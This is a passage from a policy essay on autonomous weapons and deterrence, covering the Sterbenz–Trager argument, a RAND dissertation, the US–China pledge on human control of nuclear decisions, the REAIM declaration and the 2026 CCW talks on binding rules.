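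The result is weaker evidence against the pessimists than it looks. If the groups were of equal size, a standard test would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30 percent of one group choosing an option and 80 percent of the other. More importantly, the researchers had scripted the rival to escalate in every round, whatever the players did, so the exercise could not show whether a state eases off under pressure. Neither side chose whether to hand its decisions to a machine, either. The language models in simulated crises faced opponents that reacted, and the models mostly pressed back, but this is only indirect evidence of how governments would behave.

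In a real crisis, the way rivals respond to each other may also change over time. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes a conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 that escalated quickly to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan but lasted only days. Two nuclear powers may answer pressure with pressure while the stakes are low, then ease off as the danger of nuclear war grows. One case cannot establish this pattern, but if it exists, a rule designed for one stage of a crisis would be wrong for another.

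### When war would be ruinous anyway

Sterbenz and Trager argue that autonomous weapons will change little between states that can do each other great damage. They reason that a state that would never fight has an incentive to pretend that it would, so an opponent believes a threat only if the state making it has shown that it will bear costs comparable to those of a war. A state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of war.

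Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a strong state has a 90 percent chance of defeating a weak one. It expects to gain 90 from a war, before subtracting its losses. If it would lose soldiers and equipment worth 95, it will not fight. If autonomous weapons cut those losses to 20, it will fight, and its threats become believable. Against an equal, the same state has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 50, but its opponent's missiles would also do damage worth 500 to its cities. War is then worth −545 with soldiers and −470 with machines, so its threats would not be believable in either case.

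Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect equally matched states to keep showing resolve in ways that expose them to loss, such as placing troops where they might die. As machines take over more of the fighting, a willingness to risk lives may become an even stronger signal.

This argument treats autonomous weapons as a cheaper kind of force that leaders can still choose not to use. An irrevocable rule works differently, because the boats will fire even if the war is worth −470 to the government that sent them. When war would be ruinous, an ordinary threat is least believable and a rule without an override would add the most. Sterbenz and Trager accept that a believable deterrent may need machines that can act after an enemy has destroyed the government. So their conclusion holds for most of the weapons states are now building but would fail for a true doomsday device. They also accept that fast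 weapons may make first strikes more attractive, even between equals.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a dissertation submitted in 2023 and published in July 2026, reaches a more worrying conclusion about disputes over weaker countries. In its game-theoretic model, major powers confront each other over a third country, and autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a state's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is certain. The dissertation also found that the use of robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervention in a proposed scenario.

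All three effects can occur even if leaders make every decision themselves. They can also increase the risk of war without leaving both major powers worse off, since an attacker with better odds may gain. The dissertation advises the United States to improve its chance of winning and make mobilization cheaper, so that rivals find its promise to defend the third country more credible. These steps would be a kind of commitment, but they would work by making the government more willing to fight rather than by removing its choice.

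### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). If both countries keep to it, neither can commit itself to a nuclear response by automating it without an override, so the third premise fails for nuclear weapons. The principle does not cover conventional weapons, and automating their use could still lead to a crisis in which the two governments have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which has the Perimeter system, was not a party to the agreement.

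The declaration at the REAIM summit was broader but weaker. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed its 20 non-binding principles. The number had risen to 40 by late February 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, but more than 60 had endorsed the previous summit's document. It was the first REAIM declaration that neither the United States nor China supported. Ukraine signed but Russia did not, and a pledge cannot protect a state from falling behind a rival that has not made the same one.

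Some of the principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, which would make an override more likely to exist and to work. Another is that states should share information about how they oversee such weapons "where consistent with national security", which could make that oversight more visible to rivals. If a rival learns that officers can stop the system, the system loses its value as a commitment, but fears of falling behind may ease. The commitment becomes stronger if the rival learns that nobody can stop it.

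Negotiations on binding rules have advanced only slightly. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, any one of which can block a decision, met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, with its content and legal status still open. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate (AFP, 2026, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*).

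The Geneva decision does not yet change any premise. A treaty requiring a person to approve attacks would change the third premise and prevent the race to remove human approval, provided that rivals joined and complied. Altmann and Sauer favor such a treaty. They also consider a narrower agreement among the leading powers to keep swarms apart and to exempt nuclear weapons from autonomous attack. This would reduce the advantage of striking first, which might turn a spiral back into a crisis in which rivals ease off. But Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would give up so much military capability.

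Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It thinks governments may find it easier to cooperate on the use of AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. It holds this view even though New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus.

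Any treaty on human control would have to deal with software that a state can change back after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer propose that each weapon carry a sealed recorder that stores what the weapon's sensors detected and what its operators ordered. A state under suspicion would hand the encrypted record to an international body. The recorder would make cheating riskier for any state that expected to answer for it afterwards, but it could not stop a hidden rule from taking effect during a crisis.
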